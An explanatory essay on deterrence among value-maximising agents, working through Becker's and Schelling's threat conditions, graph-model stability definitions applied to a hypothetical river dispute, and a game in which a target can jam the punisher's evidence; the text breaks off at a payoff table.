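# Punishment as a deterrent among value-maximising agents: threats, counter-threats and the conditions for success

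## What a threat of punishment must do to deter

Deterrence is the prevention of an act by threatening harm to whoever commits it. In an example from *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein, 1999), Abigail wants a job and wants Burt not to apply for it, so she threatens to tell his wife about his affair if he applies. Abigail is the punisher, the agent that threatens or inflicts harm in response to an action. Burt is the target, the agent whose action the threat should prevent. Whether Burt applies depends on how much the job is worth to him, how much he fears the disclosure, and whether he believes Abigail would carry out the threat. He has reason to doubt that she would, because the affair is with her and she has her own reasons for keeping it secret.

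Most of the theory of such threats goes back to two economists, Thomas Schelling and Gary Becker. Schelling was worried about nuclear war, and in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he asked how a country can exploit force that it never uses. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, *Journal of Political Economy*) treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice between options. On his account, a person offends if the offence promises more than the same time and effort would bring elsewhere, and criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits rather than in their basic motives.

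Both men were describing a value-maximising agent, one that chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own measure, given its beliefs. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Neither man claimed that people always behave this way. Schelling conceded that the assumption might produce a caricature of real behaviour, but defended it because it makes a theory possible. He also noted that threats often fail to control madmen and small children.

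In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling used the word "compellence" for threats that aim to make the target do something. To deter, an agent can set up a threat, such as a minefield, and wait indefinitely for the target to make the first move. An agent that wants to compel usually has to start the punishment and continue until the target gives way, so it must set a deadline and make clear how much compliance is enough. The discussion below concerns only deterrence.

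### The target's calculation

Take a target that gains g by acting. Let h be the harm that punishment would do to it, p the chance of punishment if it acts, and q the chance of punishment if it refrains. Count everything from the position in which the target refrains and nobody punishes it. Its two options then have these expected values:

- acting: g − p × h
- refraining: −q × h

The target refrains if the second value is at least as high as the first (treating a tie as restraint). Adding p × h to both sides gives the deterrence condition:

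(p − q) × h ≥ g

Suppose that acting is worth 3 to the target and being punished is worth −10. If punishment follows half of all acts and a tenth of all abstentions, the expected value is 3 − 5 = −2 for acting and −1 for refraining, so the target refrains. The condition is met because acting raises the probability of punishment by 0.4, and 0.4 × 10 = 4, which exceeds 3.

Now let p and q both equal 0.3. Acting is worth 3 − 3 = 0 and refraining is worth −3, so the target acts. A harsher punishment does not change this. If h is 1,000, acting is worth −297 and refraining is worth −300. Acting is still better by 3, the target's original gain, because the risk of punishment is the same whether or not it acts.

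The q term is easy to forget because people who make threats tend to focus on what they will do to the disobedient. Schelling insisted that "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if the listener also believes that stopping will keep him safe. A threat can even backfire if an enemy thinks an attack is coming anyway and that striking first would blunt it. In that case q exceeds p, the left side of the condition turns negative, and the threat becomes a further reason to act. Schelling had surprise attack in mind, where a country that looks ready to strike regardless of provocation gives its rival a motive to go first.

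All of these quantities are the target's own estimates. Even perfect surveillance does not deter a target who does not know about it. The harm is also judged by the target at the moment of choosing, and delay makes it count for less. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (Wang and Pei, 2019) models drunk drivers who divide the weight of a future punishment by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k measures impatience. If kt equals 1, a harm of 10 counts as 5. In the worked case, the left side of the condition then falls from 4 to 2, and the target goes ahead, although the same punishment would have deterred them if it were immediate.

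Often only the target knows the gain g. Eaton and Engers (1994), in *Threats and Promises*, studied a country that tries to stop a neighbour from polluting over two periods without knowing whether the neighbour gains a little by polluting or a lot. A mild sanction, whose harm lies between the two possible gains, deters only the low-gain neighbour. That neighbour may therefore pollute in the first period and accept the sanction, hoping the punisher will mistake it for the high-gain type and decide that sanctions are not worth renewing. In some of their cases, trying to influence the neighbour leads to more pollution than a firm policy of doing nothing. If the country also has a harsher sanction that would deter either type, the low-gain neighbour no longer has this incentive to pollute early, but the high-gain neighbour now has a reason to behave well at first, so that it faces only the mild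 sanction later, and then pollute.

### Why evidence matters as much as severity

Catching people costs money. Becker cited American public spending of more than $3 billion on police and courts in 1965, and roughly $500 for each reported major felony. Raising a fine costs almost nothing by comparison. He concluded that if offenders respond only to the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment, a society minimises its losses by letting that probability fall close to zero and raising the punishment to compensate. He thought this saving was a promising explanation for why eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England and America caught few criminals and punished them severely.

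The result holds when q is zero, as in Becker's model, which leaves out convictions of people who did nothing. Including those convictions changes the trade between p and the size of the harm. If g is 3 and q is 0.1, a harm of 7.5 is enough to deter when p is 0.5. When p is 0.12, the gap between p and q is only 0.02, and the harm has to reach 150. A target that refrains then still expects to lose 15, five times what it gave up by refraining. When p is 0.1, refraining doesn't lower the chance of punishment, so no punishment is large enough to deter.

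The deterrent effect of a threat therefore depends on the severity of the punishment, h, multiplied by how much more likely the target is to be punished for acting than for refraining. A large enough h will in principle deter if the punisher can tell acting from refraining even slightly, but no h will deter if it can't. Schelling remarked that a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. This is true when q, the chance of punishing a target that refrained, is zero. When the punisher makes mistakes, even a threat that works is carried out against some targets that obeyed it, and a larger punishment does them more harm.

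Judges have long claimed that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker showed that in his model this can be true only if offenders like risk. With false alarms, when q is above zero, it can also be true of offenders who don't like risk, because raising p, the chance of catching the guilty, by a tenth while q stays fixed widens the gap between p and q by more than a tenth. In the worked case, raising p from 0.5 to 0.55 lifts the left side of the condition from 4 to 4.5, while raising h by a tenth lifts it only to 4.4.

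How to count q is open to argument. In the standard economic theory, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe it, convicting an innocent person damages deterrence just as acquitting a guilty one does. This fits the condition, since raising q by a point has the same effect as lowering p by a point. Henrik Lando, a professor of law and economics, objects that this is wrong for cases of mistaken identity. Someone who decides against robbing a bank can't be convicted of that robbery, because it never happens. He might still go to prison for somebody else's crime, but that could also happen if he robbed the bank. The objection seems right, and it is consistent with the condition, because a risk that the target runs equally in both cases adds the same amount to p and q and cancels out. The wrongful convictions that weaken deterrence come from errors that make restraint look like the act, as when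 an inspector misreads an honest tax return.

Punishers can sometimes improve their evidence by changing what they forbid. Schelling advised tying threats to visible deeds rather than to intentions, such as by punishing people for carrying weapons instead of for using them, or for being near a crime instead of for committing it. Such a rule is easier to apply, but it also catches people who carried a weapon and would never have used it, so q rises too, which offsets some of the gain from a higher p.

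### The punisher's own choice

Neither p nor q is a fact of nature. Each depends on an agent that looks at some evidence and decides whether to punish, and that agent has interests of its own. Let m be its belief, after seeing the evidence, that the target acted. Let b be what it gains by punishing a target that did act, e what it loses by punishing one that did not, and c the cost of punishing at all. Unless something binds it, it punishes only when this is worth more than holding back:

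m × b − (1 − m) × e > c

With b = 6, e = 4 and c = 2, the punisher needs to be more than 60 per cent sure.

A threat that deters well can make the punisher less confident that the target has acted. Suppose that evidence implicates the target in half of the cases where it acts and a tenth of the cases where it abstains. If the punisher initially put the chance of the target acting at 0.3, such evidence will make it about 68 per cent sure that the target acted, and it will punish. But if the threat works so well that the initial chance is only 0.05, the same evidence will leave the punisher about 21 per cent sure. It will then treat the evidence as a probable false alarm and not punish, and a target that foresees this has less reason to refrain.

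The harder problem is b. Punishment comes after the act and does not undo it. For Schelling, a true threat is an announcement that the punisher will do something it would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. If the punisher would want to do it anyway, as a householder would want to call the police on a trespasser, Schelling preferred to call the announcement a warning.

He illustrated the point with a small game in which the target moves first and has two options. If it takes the option it prefers and the punisher then does what is best for itself, the target gets 2 and the punisher gets 1. The punisher can instead spoil the outcome, leaving both with 0. The target's other option gives it 1. The target's gain from acting is therefore 1 and the harm of punishment is 2, so a certain punishment would deter it. But punishing would leave the punisher 1 worse off and bring it nothing.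 The target knows this, so it takes its preferred option and gets 2. If the punisher can bind itself to spoil the outcome, the target settles for 1 and no punishment is carried out. The threat works if the target believes it, even if punishing would hurt the punisher more than the target.

A credible threat is one that the punisher would carry out when the time came, either because doing so would then be its best choice or because it is bound to. A commitment is a step that fixes an agent's later response, so that it cannot or will not reconsider. Schelling collected several ways to make one. The punisher can stake its reputation on following through, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to someone whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further costs. An army can burn the bridge behind it so that it cannot retreat. A donor that would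 never cut off all aid over a misspent grant can cut a little for each small misuse, and the first few cuts make the rest believable. In Eaton and Engers's model, the punisher pays the whole cost of a sanction before the target chooses, as a state pays for an army in peacetime. Carrying out the sanction then brings the punisher no further cost but also no gain, so they call the commitment only weakly credible.

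Abigail could pay somebody to inform Burt's wife if he applies. Finkelstein sketches an argument that Abigail could not simply bluff if she and Burt are both rational and each knows that the other is. If bluffing were rational for Abigail, Burt would work that out and ignore her. Finkelstein grants that people do bluff successfully. The argument is strongest for a punisher that repeats the same threat to targets who can see what happens to those who defy it.

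Whether to make a sincere threat is a separate calculation. Finkelstein reports a test from the philosopher David Gauthier: an agent should threaten if the expected result, including the loss from following through when the threat fails, is better than that of staying silent. Suppose the punisher would lose 10 if the target acted and a further 5 by punishing, and that without a threat the target would act with a probability of 0.8. Staying silent then means an expected loss of 8. If the punisher always sees what the target did, the expected loss from a binding threat is 15 times the probability that the target acts anyway, so the threat is better than silence if that probability is below about 0.53. Once the target has acted, however, carrying out the threat only adds to the punisher's loss.

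Gauthier tried to close this gap by reasoning alone. He argued that a rational agent should choose the best plan and then carry it out without reconsidering each step, much as it should keep a promise that has already paid off. The difficulty, as Finkelstein explains, is that someone whose threat has failed wishes she had never made it, while someone who keeps a promise is still glad to have made it. Gauthier then defended policies of threatening instead of single threats, but later accepted an objection to that as well. Finkelstein thinks his earlier approach can be rescued by treating a threat as a gamble that was worth taking at the start. The target still has to decide whether the punisher reasons this way, and it needs much less trust if the punisher can show that it has made backing down impossible.

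### Where a threat can fail

Each common failure shows up as a change in one term of the two conditions.

- The punisher does not see the act, and p sinks towards q. The target may arrange this itself by jamming or muddying the evidence.
- Punishment hits the innocent as often as the guilty, and q climbs to meet p. Punishing a whole group for the act of one unknown member comes close to this.
- Punishing costs too much. When c outweighs what the punisher would gain, an unbound punisher holds back, and a target that knows it sets p near zero however good the evidence is.
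- The target can retaliate, which adds the expected damage to c.
- The target has nothing to lose, because its situation is already as bad as the punisher could make it or because it expects the worst whatever it does; h is then close to zero. A threat can create this condition. Schelling warned that a promise of all-out retaliation for any offence gives an enemy that has decided to offend every reason to open with an all-out strike. In law enforcement this is the problem of marginal deterrence, one of the extensions of the basic theory that Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, survey: a kidnapper who already faces the maximum penalty has no legal reason to spare the victim.

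## Threats and counter-threats as a sequence of moves

The deterrence condition covers a single exchange, in which the target acts or refrains and the punisher then punishes or holds back. It counts any retaliation by the target only as an added loss to the punisher. In many disputes, however, the target's reply determines whether the threat works at all. The graph model for conflict resolution, a branch of game theory, includes such replies. It represents a dispute as a set of situations connected by possible moves, and analysts use it to check whether anyone would want to leave each situation, given what the others could do next.

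*Non-Cooperative Stability Definitions for Strategic Analysis of Generic Water Resources Conflicts* (Madani and Hipel, 2011) traces the approach to Nigel Howard's 1971 book on metagames. Howard broke with mainstream game theory by considering only which outcomes each side prefers, not how much it prefers them. Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel extended his method in 1979 and 1984, and Liping Fang, Hipel and Marc Kilgour then developed it into the graph model. Agents in the graph model consider the likely response to a move before making it, as chess players do, but they can move in any order or stay where they are.

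### States, moves and rankings

A state is a full description of what every agent is currently doing. Kilgour, Hipel and Fang (1992), in *The Graph Model for Conflicts as a Negotiation Support Tool*, modelled the 1986 dispute over Canadian lumber exports to the United States with seven yes-or-no options, such as whether Canada taxes its own exports and whether the US Commerce Department keeps its import duty. These options give 128 combinations, which they reduced to 13 states by removing the impossible ones and merging equivalent ones. In one of these states, Canada taxes its exports, the Commerce Department drops the duty and the American lumber industry withdraws its complaint. The analysis identified this state as an equilibrium, meaning that no agent has reason to leave it, and the real dispute ended there. But they built the model after the event, so the match is not evidence that the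 method can predict outcomes.

In the basic graph model, each agent controls certain moves between states and ranks all the states from best to worst. Rankings are much easier to establish than the numbers g and h of the deterrence condition, but they can't show whether a one-in-ten chance of punishment outweighs a given gain. The model therefore has no probabilities. Analysts use it to check whether the punisher could respond and, in some versions, whether the punisher would want to.

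Suppose an upstream country is thinking of diverting a river it shares with a downstream neighbour. In state s, the river flows as it always has. The upstream country, the target, can move from s to t by diverting the water. The downstream country, the punisher, can then move from t to u by closing its port to the upstream country's exports. From u, the upstream country can move to v by cutting off the electricity it sells downstream, and neither country can undo any of these moves.

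### Four definitions of stability

Kato (2023), in *Categorical Approach to Conflict Resolution*, gives the four standard definitions of a stable state for any number of agents. They are simpler with one target and one punisher. Write T(x) for the states that the target can reach from x in one move, and T⁺(x) for those among them that it likes better than x. P(x) and P⁺(x) are the same for the punisher. Write x ≽ y when the target likes x at least as much as y. Then s is stable for the target in the following senses:

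- Nash stability: the target has no move that improves its position. T⁺(s) is empty.
- General metarationality: whenever the target improves its position, the punisher has a reply that leaves the target no better off than at s. For every t in T⁺(s) there is a u in P(t) with s ≽ u.
- Symmetric metarationality: the punisher has such a reply, and the target can't escape its effect by moving again. For every t in T⁺(s) there is a u in P(t) with s ≽ u, and also s ≽ v for every v in T(u).
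- Sequential stability: the punisher has such a reply and would itself rather make it than not. For every t in T⁺(s) there is a u in P⁺(t) with s ≽ u.

In these terms, deterrence occurs at a state that is not Nash stable for the target but is stable under one of the other definitions. The target would gain by moving if no one replied, and it stays only because of the reply it expects.

Howard's general and symmetric metarationality both allow a punisher to harm itself to block the target, so they count threats that it might never carry out. Fraser and Hipel's sequential stability counts only replies that the punisher would want to make. Every state that is symmetrically metarational or sequentially stable is also generally metarational, but symmetric metarationality and sequential stability do not imply each other. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) proves these relations,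 and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. The proof does not assume that preferences are consistent, so it covers even an agent that prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

Kato applies the definitions to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Only mutual defection is Nash stable for both players. Mutual cooperation is stable under the other three definitions if the players can change their choices. A player who defects improves her position, but the other then gains by defecting too, which leaves her worse off than before. She can then leave mutual defection only by cooperating alone, which is worse still. The threat that deters her comes from the players' ordinary interests, without anyone having to announce it.

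The target stays at s only if the punisher can answer every move from s that would make the target better off. In another of Kato's examples, the target is deterred from moving to t, but then gains a second attractive move, to a state w, that the punisher can't answer. The threat still deters the move to t, but s is no longer stable. If the upstream country could pump groundwater from under the border instead of diverting the river, the threat to close the port in response to a diversion would not keep it at s.

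### A counter-move, an empty threat and a counter-threat

The upstream country ranks the states t, s, u, v, from best to worst. It would like the water, but not if it loses access to the port, and it would lose its only customer if it cut off the electricity. The downstream country ranks the states s, u, t, v. It wants the river left alone, but if the river is diverted, it would rather close the port, because its farmers dislike the competing imports. Losing the electricity is its worst outcome.

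The threat deters the upstream country. Diverting the river leads to u, which the upstream country likes less than s, and its further move to v only makes things worse for it. The downstream country also prefers u to t. State s is therefore stable under every definition except Nash.

Suppose that another buyer offers a high price for the electricity. With the diverted water and the new contract, the upstream country would be better off at v than at s, so its ranking becomes t, v, s, u. Closing the port still hurts the upstream country, but it can now move from u to v. State s is therefore no longer symmetric metarational, though it is still sequentially stable, because sequential stability depends only on the punisher's immediate reply and not on the target's next move.

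Suppose there is again no buyer, and the downstream country now ranks the states s, t, u, v, perhaps because it needs the port fees. It can still close the port and hurt the upstream country, but it would prefer not to. State s is still metarational in both senses but is no longer sequentially stable. This single change in the ranking produces Schelling's problem of a threat that nobody would want to carry out.

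A counter-threat is a threat by the target to harm the punisher if the punishment is carried out. None of these cases involves one, but one arises if the other buyer offers only a modest price. Once the port is closed, the upstream country would then rather sell its electricity elsewhere than keep supplying the downstream country, though it would still be worse off than at s. Its ranking is t, s, v, u, and the downstream country's is again s, u, t, v. Under all three non-Nash definitions, the threat deters. But if the downstream country closes the port, it loses its electricity, which leaves it worse off than if it had accepted the diversion. If it looks that far ahead, it will leave the port open, and an upstream country that foresees this will divert the river.

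| Case | Target's ranking | Punisher's ranking | General | Symmetric | Sequential | If both look ahead to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working threat | t, s, u, v | s, u, t, v | stable | stable | stable | target refrains |
| Counter-move pays | t, v, s, u | s, u, t, v | stable | unstable | stable | target acts |
| Threat not credible | t, s, u, v | s, t, u, v | stable | stable | unstable | target acts |
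| Counter-threat | t, s, v, u | s, u, t, v | stable | stable | stable | target acts |

The definitions detect the counter-threat when applied to the punisher at t instead of the target at s. The downstream country would gain by moving from t to u, but the upstream country would answer by moving to v, which it prefers to u and which leaves the downstream country worse off than at t. So t is sequentially stable for the punisher, for the same reason that s is for the target. Both s and t are then equilibria, along with v, which nobody can leave, and the analysis doesn't determine whether the upstream country will stay at s or move to t. Limited-move stability, another definition in Kilgour and colleagues' survey, lets the analyst set how many moves ahead the agents look, and with three moves of foresight the answer is t.

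Whether a counter-threat works therefore depends on how far ahead the punisher looks, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't contain that information. A government that closes the port in anger and considers the electricity afterwards has a stronger deterrent than one that works everything out first, provided its neighbour knows this. In experiments, people often punish those who have punished them.

### Changing what the target believes

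So far, both countries have known which moves are possible. In real disputes, the target has to judge whether the punisher could carry out its threat, and other parties try to influence that judgement. In *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), Kato adds these attempts to the model. A military exercise, an announcement or a leak leaves everybody in the same state s, so the older models treat it as having no effect. Kato pairs each state with a record of what each agent has evidence for. A physical move changes the state, while an exercise or a leak changes only the record.

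For each move, the record can contain evidence that the move is available, evidence that it isn't, both, or neither. The agent still has to treat the move as either available or unavailable, so it needs a rule for when the evidence is mixed or missing. Each of those two cases can be settled either way, which gives four possible rules.

Kato's main example has three agents. The target can move from s to t, and the punisher can respond by moving to u if it has the means. A third party wants the target to move. Suppose the target's only evidence is that the punisher lacks the means, so it isn't deterred. The punisher then holds an exercise, which the target takes as evidence that the punisher does have the means. If the target resolves this mixed evidence by concluding that the punisher has the means, it now perceives the threat and stays at s. If it concludes that the punisher lacks them, the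 exercise achieves nothing.

The reverse can happen to a target that believes in the threat. If the third party leaks that the punisher is bluffing, the target again has mixed evidence. A target that takes mixed evidence to mean there is no threat then stops perceiving one and has reason to act, while the other kind of target ignores the leak. Kato calls an action "deterrence-enabling" if it removes the target's reason to act and "provocation-enabling" if it supplies one, provided that the agent performing it welcomes the result. The evidence need not be true, so a successful bluff counts.

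In these cases, the exercise and the leak change the threatened agent's belief, which in the deterrence condition is its estimate of p. The punisher's ability to punish and its knowledge of what the target has done stay the same. A target that tampers with the punisher's evidence attacks that knowledge instead.

If the target learns that the punisher has another possible reply, s can only become more stable in the target's eyes, whereas learning that it has another move of its own can only make s less stable, because that move may offer a new way to gain or to escape punishment. A downstream country whose neighbour has a good alternative buyer could therefore restore its threat without any show of strength, by convincing the neighbour that the buyer will back out.

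Kato also separates beliefs about what the punisher can do from beliefs about what it wants to do. Doubts about its abilities can undermine stability under all the definitions except Nash. Doubts about its intentions affect only sequential stability, since the two metarational definitions don't depend on what the punisher wants.

The 1995 contest between two DVD formats illustrates the difference. Philips and Sony had one format, and Toshiba, Matsushita and Time Warner had the other. A group of computer companies that included Apple, IBM and Microsoft wanted a single standard, and either camp needed its support. The group could always have refused to back a camp that launched alone, so under general metarationality both camps were deterred throughout. Under sequential stability, deterrence changed during the year. After the group publicly called for one format in May, both camps expected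 it to refuse a camp that launched alone. Over the summer, on Kato's reading, Toshiba's camp came to think that the group favoured its format, and it was no longer deterred from launching alone. A message in September restored the deterrent.

The case doesn't test the theory, because Kato reconstructed the companies' rankings and the private messages of that summer are known only from two second-hand accounts that disagree. But the case does show why an analyst who asks only whether somebody could punish may miss the important changes.

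Kato shows that once an agent has evidence on both sides of a question, further evidence can't change its view. A punisher that has cast doubt on its own intentions would then benefit or suffer from that doubt indefinitely. The result depends on the assumption that evidence never goes away, which Kato acknowledges rules out corrections and discredited sources. Since a government accused of bluffing will usually attack the source of the accusation, the result probably holds for a short crisis at most.

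### Threats joined with promises

To deter, a threat must be capable as well as credible. Zagare (2023), in *Double deterrence*, calls a threat capable if carrying it out would leave the other side worse off than the status quo. In the river example, the threat to close the port is capable if the upstream country prefers s to u. If the upstream country has hardly any exports, the threat may not deter it, even if its neighbour is eager to close the port.

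A credible and capable threat also needs Schelling's assurance that a target which stops will be left alone. The economist Roger Myerson argues in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (2018) that this promise must be as credible as the threat, but making one credible can undermine the other. A government that constantly talks about its readiness to fight may convince its rivals that it will fight whatever they do, while one that plainly hates war may convince them that it will never fight.

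The graph model can also represent the promise if we add a state x, in which the downstream country closes its port although nobody has touched the river. The upstream country likes x less than u, since at u it at least has the water. If it expects the port to close in any case, it will divert the river. Under the definitions, s is still stable for the upstream country, because they compare the results of acting with s itself, on the assumption that a target which stays at s can keep it. But if the downstream country prefers x to s, it has an improving move from s. An equilibrium must be stable for both countries, and the promise of restraint corresponds to the requirement that s be stable for the downstream country, which is the punisher.

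The target may be able to enforce the promise. If the upstream country can still divert the river after the port closes, it will want to, and the downstream country will end up at u, which it likes less than s. Each country's threat then keeps the other at s. If the chance to divert the river will soon pass, the upstream country loses this protection and has reason to act first.

Myerson thinks that a weak country usually has to prove its resolve, because fighting is so dangerous for it, while a very strong one has more trouble proving its restraint, because it could profit from using force even when unprovoked. He recommends that a very strong country submit to the judgement of neutral observers, who can say publicly whether a provocation occurred and whether the response was fair. Voters are a weaker safeguard in his view, because they tend to reward leaders for resolve and to see reassurance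 of an enemy as weakness. If a rival plans to strike only in retaliation for an earlier act against it, a believable promise not to repeat that act removes its reason to strike, so no threat is needed.

The essay offers arguments but no data, and its claim about strong countries is the most open to doubt. A strong country may be able to threaten so much more harm that its threats deter even if it has a poor reputation for restraint. The deterrence condition allows this as long as p exceeds q.

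### Rival punishers

A target may face two punishers with opposite demands. Suppose that A punishes it for acting and B punishes it for refraining. Let p, q and h describe A's threat as before. Let k be the harm that B inflicts, r the chance that B punishes restraint and r′ the chance that B punishes the act. The target's options are now worth:

- acting: g − p × h − r′ × k
- refraining: −q × h − r × k

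The target refrains if:

(p − q) × h ≥ g + (r − r′) × k

For A, B's threat has the same effect as a larger gain from acting. In the worked case from the previous section, A's threat came to 0.4 × 10 = 4, enough to outweigh a gain of 3. If B now punishes restraint half the time with a harm of 4, and never punishes the act, A's threat has to outweigh 3 + 2 = 5 and fails. The target acts, at an expected value of −2, because refraining would give it −3. With no threats it would have had 3, so it is 5 worse off. B gets the act it wanted, and A has to punish half the time without having deterred the target. A can restore deterrence by raising h to 12.5, but B can respond by raising k. Raising h makes both options worse for the target, because A sometimes punishes restraint by mistake, and raising k makes restraint worse still.

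A rival to the threatening power can also help the target by giving it an alternative. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model two hegemons, dominant powers that use trade to pressure other countries. A stronger rival gives those countries a better outside option. When the two hegemons export similar goods, the countries under pressure can switch between them, so containing the rival becomes attractive. When the hegemons care mainly about profit and little about influence, they accommodate each other instead. In the river example, the electricity buyer has the same role as the rival. If it offers nothing, the upstream country has no counter-threat. A modest price gives the upstream country a counter-threat, and an excellent price lets it escape the threat completely.

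A second opponent can defeat a threat without making one of its own. Zagare analyses a defender who faces two challengers, the second of whom moves only after the first has upset the status quo. When the defender would rather give way than fight, and the first challenger will fight only if the second joins in, the outcome depends on what the second would do. If the second would stay out, the first makes no demand, because it foresees that the defender would refuse and that it would then have to back down, which it likes less than the status quo. If the second would join in, the first is ready to fight, so it makes its demand and the defender gives way to avoid a war against both.

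## An agent that can jam the punisher's evidence

A country can see the water level fall if its upstream neighbour diverts a river, but many other acts are easier to hide. A government can build a bomb in a tunnel, and a hacker can work through somebody else's computer. The punisher then depends on a signal, which is imperfect evidence of what the target did. Signal disruption, or jamming, is any act by the target that makes the signal less informative. *Deterrence games and the disruption of information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2024) works out how deterrence changes when the punisher doesn't know whether the target can jam.

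### A secret act and an unreliable signal

Their game has one punisher and one target, and it runs in four steps:

1. Chance decides whether the target is able to jam. The target learns the answer, but the punisher knows only that the probability is β.
2. The target secretly acts or refrains. If it is able to jam, it also decides whether to do so.
3. The punisher receives a signal, which is either bad (the target seems to have acted) or good (it seems to have refrained). An unjammed signal is right with probability α, which lies between ½ and 1. A jammed signal is a coin toss, and the punisher can't tell that it is jammed.
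4. The punisher punishes or holds back, and the game ends.

The payoffs are as follows, with the target's first in each cell:

| | Punisher holds back | Punisher punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Target refrains | w₁, 1 | r₁, r₂ |
| Target acts | 1, 0 | 0, w₂ |

The letters stand for numbers between 0 and 1, with r₁ below w₁ and r₂ below w₂. The target's best outcome is to act and escape punishment, and its worst is to act and suffer it. The punisher's best outcome is that the target refrains and gives it no reason to strike, and its worst is that the target acts and goes unpunished. The worked example below uses payoffs from an example by Ma and colleagues, with w₁ = 0.625, r₁ = 0.125, w₂ = 0.75 and r₂ = 0.5.

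Schelling's problem of a punisher that would rather not follow through does not arise here. Punishment in this model destroys whatever the target has built, so a punisher facing a target that has acted gets w₂ by punishing and 0 by holding back. Its difficulty is that punishing an innocent target costs it 1 − r₂. With no separate cost of punishing, the earlier condition for punishing becomes:

m × w₂ > (1 − m) × (1 − r₂)

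As before, m is the punisher's belief that the target acted. In the example, m must exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4.

### Why only a guilty target jams

A target that can jam the signal does so only if it acts. Any target wants a good signal, because the punisher is never more likely to punish after a good signal than after a bad one. If α = 0.7, jamming raises the probability of a good signal from 30 to 50 per cent for a target that acts, but lowers it from 70 to 50 per cent for a target that refrains.

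The argument holds only if the punisher cannot detect the jamming. If it could, it would conclude that the target had acted, and jamming would be pointless.

### When the punisher simply follows its signal

Suppose that the punisher punishes after every bad signal and never after a good one. With α = 0.7, the target's options are worth:

- refraining: α × w₁ + (1 − α) × r₁ = 0.4375 + 0.0375 = 0.475
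- acting without being able to jam: 1 − α = 0.3
- acting and jamming: ½

The threat deters a target unless the target can jam the punisher's evidence. Jamming lowers p, the chance of punishment after acting, from 0.7 to 0.5, but leaves q, the chance of punishment after refraining, at 0.3. A punished target loses 1 if it acted but only w₁ − r₁ = 0.5 if it refrained, so the deterrence condition must weight p and q by these losses. Acting gains the target 1 − w₁ = 0.375, so the threat deters if p × 1 − q × 0.5 ≥ 0.375. The left side is 0.55 without jamming and 0.35 with it.

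Comparing the same three payoffs for any α gives two cut-offs. Refraining beats acting without jamming if α is above (1 − r₁) / (1 + w₁ − r₁), which is 0.583 in the example. Acting and jamming beats refraining if α is below (½ − r₁) / (w₁ − r₁), which is 0.75. Between these cut-offs, the signal deters a target that can't jam it but not one that can.

The punisher must also want to follow its signal. If β is 0.4 and only jammers act, a bad signal comes from a jammer with probability ½ × 0.4 = 0.2 and from an innocent target with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The punisher's belief m is then 0.2 / 0.38 = 0.53, so it punishes. A good signal comes from a jammer with probability 0.2 and from an innocent target with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. This makes m equal to 0.32, so the punisher holds back. Setting m to the punisher's threshold in each case gives the limits on β:

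2(1 − α)(1 − r₂) / [2(1 − α)(1 − r₂) + w₂] < β < 2α(1 − r₂) / [2α(1 − r₂) + w₂]

With α = 0.7, there is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises if and only if β lies between 0.3 / 1.05 = 0.286 and 0.7 / 1.45 = 0.483.

### The other four regions

Outside these limits, both sides have to be somewhat unpredictable. If β were 0.1 and only jammers acted, the punisher would see a bad signal from a jammer with probability 0.05 and from an innocent target with probability 0.27. Its belief m would be 0.16, so it would ignore the signal. This is the earlier problem of a threat that works so well that the punisher stops believing its evidence. But if the punisher ignored bad signals, targets that can't jam would act too. In equilibrium, these targets act just often enough to bring m up to 0.4, and the punisher responds to bad signals just often enough to make acting and not acting equally good for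 them.

If β were 0.6, m would be 0.3 / 0.58 = 0.52 even after a good signal. The punisher would then start to punish after good signals as well, which would deter some of the jammers.

Ma and colleagues show that the possible values of α and β fall into five regions, each with a single equilibrium:

| Precision α | Suspicion β | Punisher | Target that can jam | Target that can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
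| middling | middling | follows the signal | acts | refrains |
| high | low | ignores good signals and some bad ones | acts | sometimes acts |
| high | high | the same, but ignores fewer bad signals | sometimes acts | refrains |
| low | low | punishes all bad signals and some good ones | acts | sometimes acts |
| low | high | the same, but punishes more of the good signals | sometimes acts | refrains |

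Precision counts as high above a threshold that depends on whether the undecided target can jam. In the example, the threshold is 0.583 if it can't and 0.75 if it can. A punisher with α = 0.7 therefore moves from the second row to the first and then to the last as its suspicion grows.

If r₁ is greater than 1 − w₁, only the two high-precision rows remain. The target would then regret acting and getting caught more than it would regret missing a chance to act safely. It is cautious enough that the punisher never has to punish after a good signal.

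### What suspicion costs each side

The payoffs below are arithmetic from the paper's formulas, with α kept at 0.7.

Take β = 0.1 first. Let y be the probability that a target unable to jam acts, and x the probability that the punisher punishes after a bad signal. The punisher is undecided if m is exactly 0.4:

(0.05 + 0.63y) / (0.05 + 0.63y + 0.27(1 − y)) = 0.4

This gives y = 0.160. A target that can't jam is undecided if acting, worth 1 − 0.7x, equals refraining, worth 0.625 − 0.15x. This gives x = 0.375 / 0.55 = 0.682. The payoffs follow:

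- target that can't jam: 1 − 0.7 × 0.682 = 0.523
- target that can jam: 1 − 0.5 × 0.682 = 0.659
- punisher: 0.9 × (1 − 0.160) = 0.756

The last line uses the fact that the punisher does equally well by never punishing, in which case it gets 1 if the target refrains and 0 if the target acts.

At β = 0.4 the punisher follows its signal, so the targets get 0.5 and 0.475, as calculated above. The punisher gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 from a target that can't jam and 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 from one that can. Its average is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.66. The table adds β = 0.6, where the punisher also punishes a sixth of the good signals.

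| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher's payoff | 0.756 | 0.660 | 0.621 |
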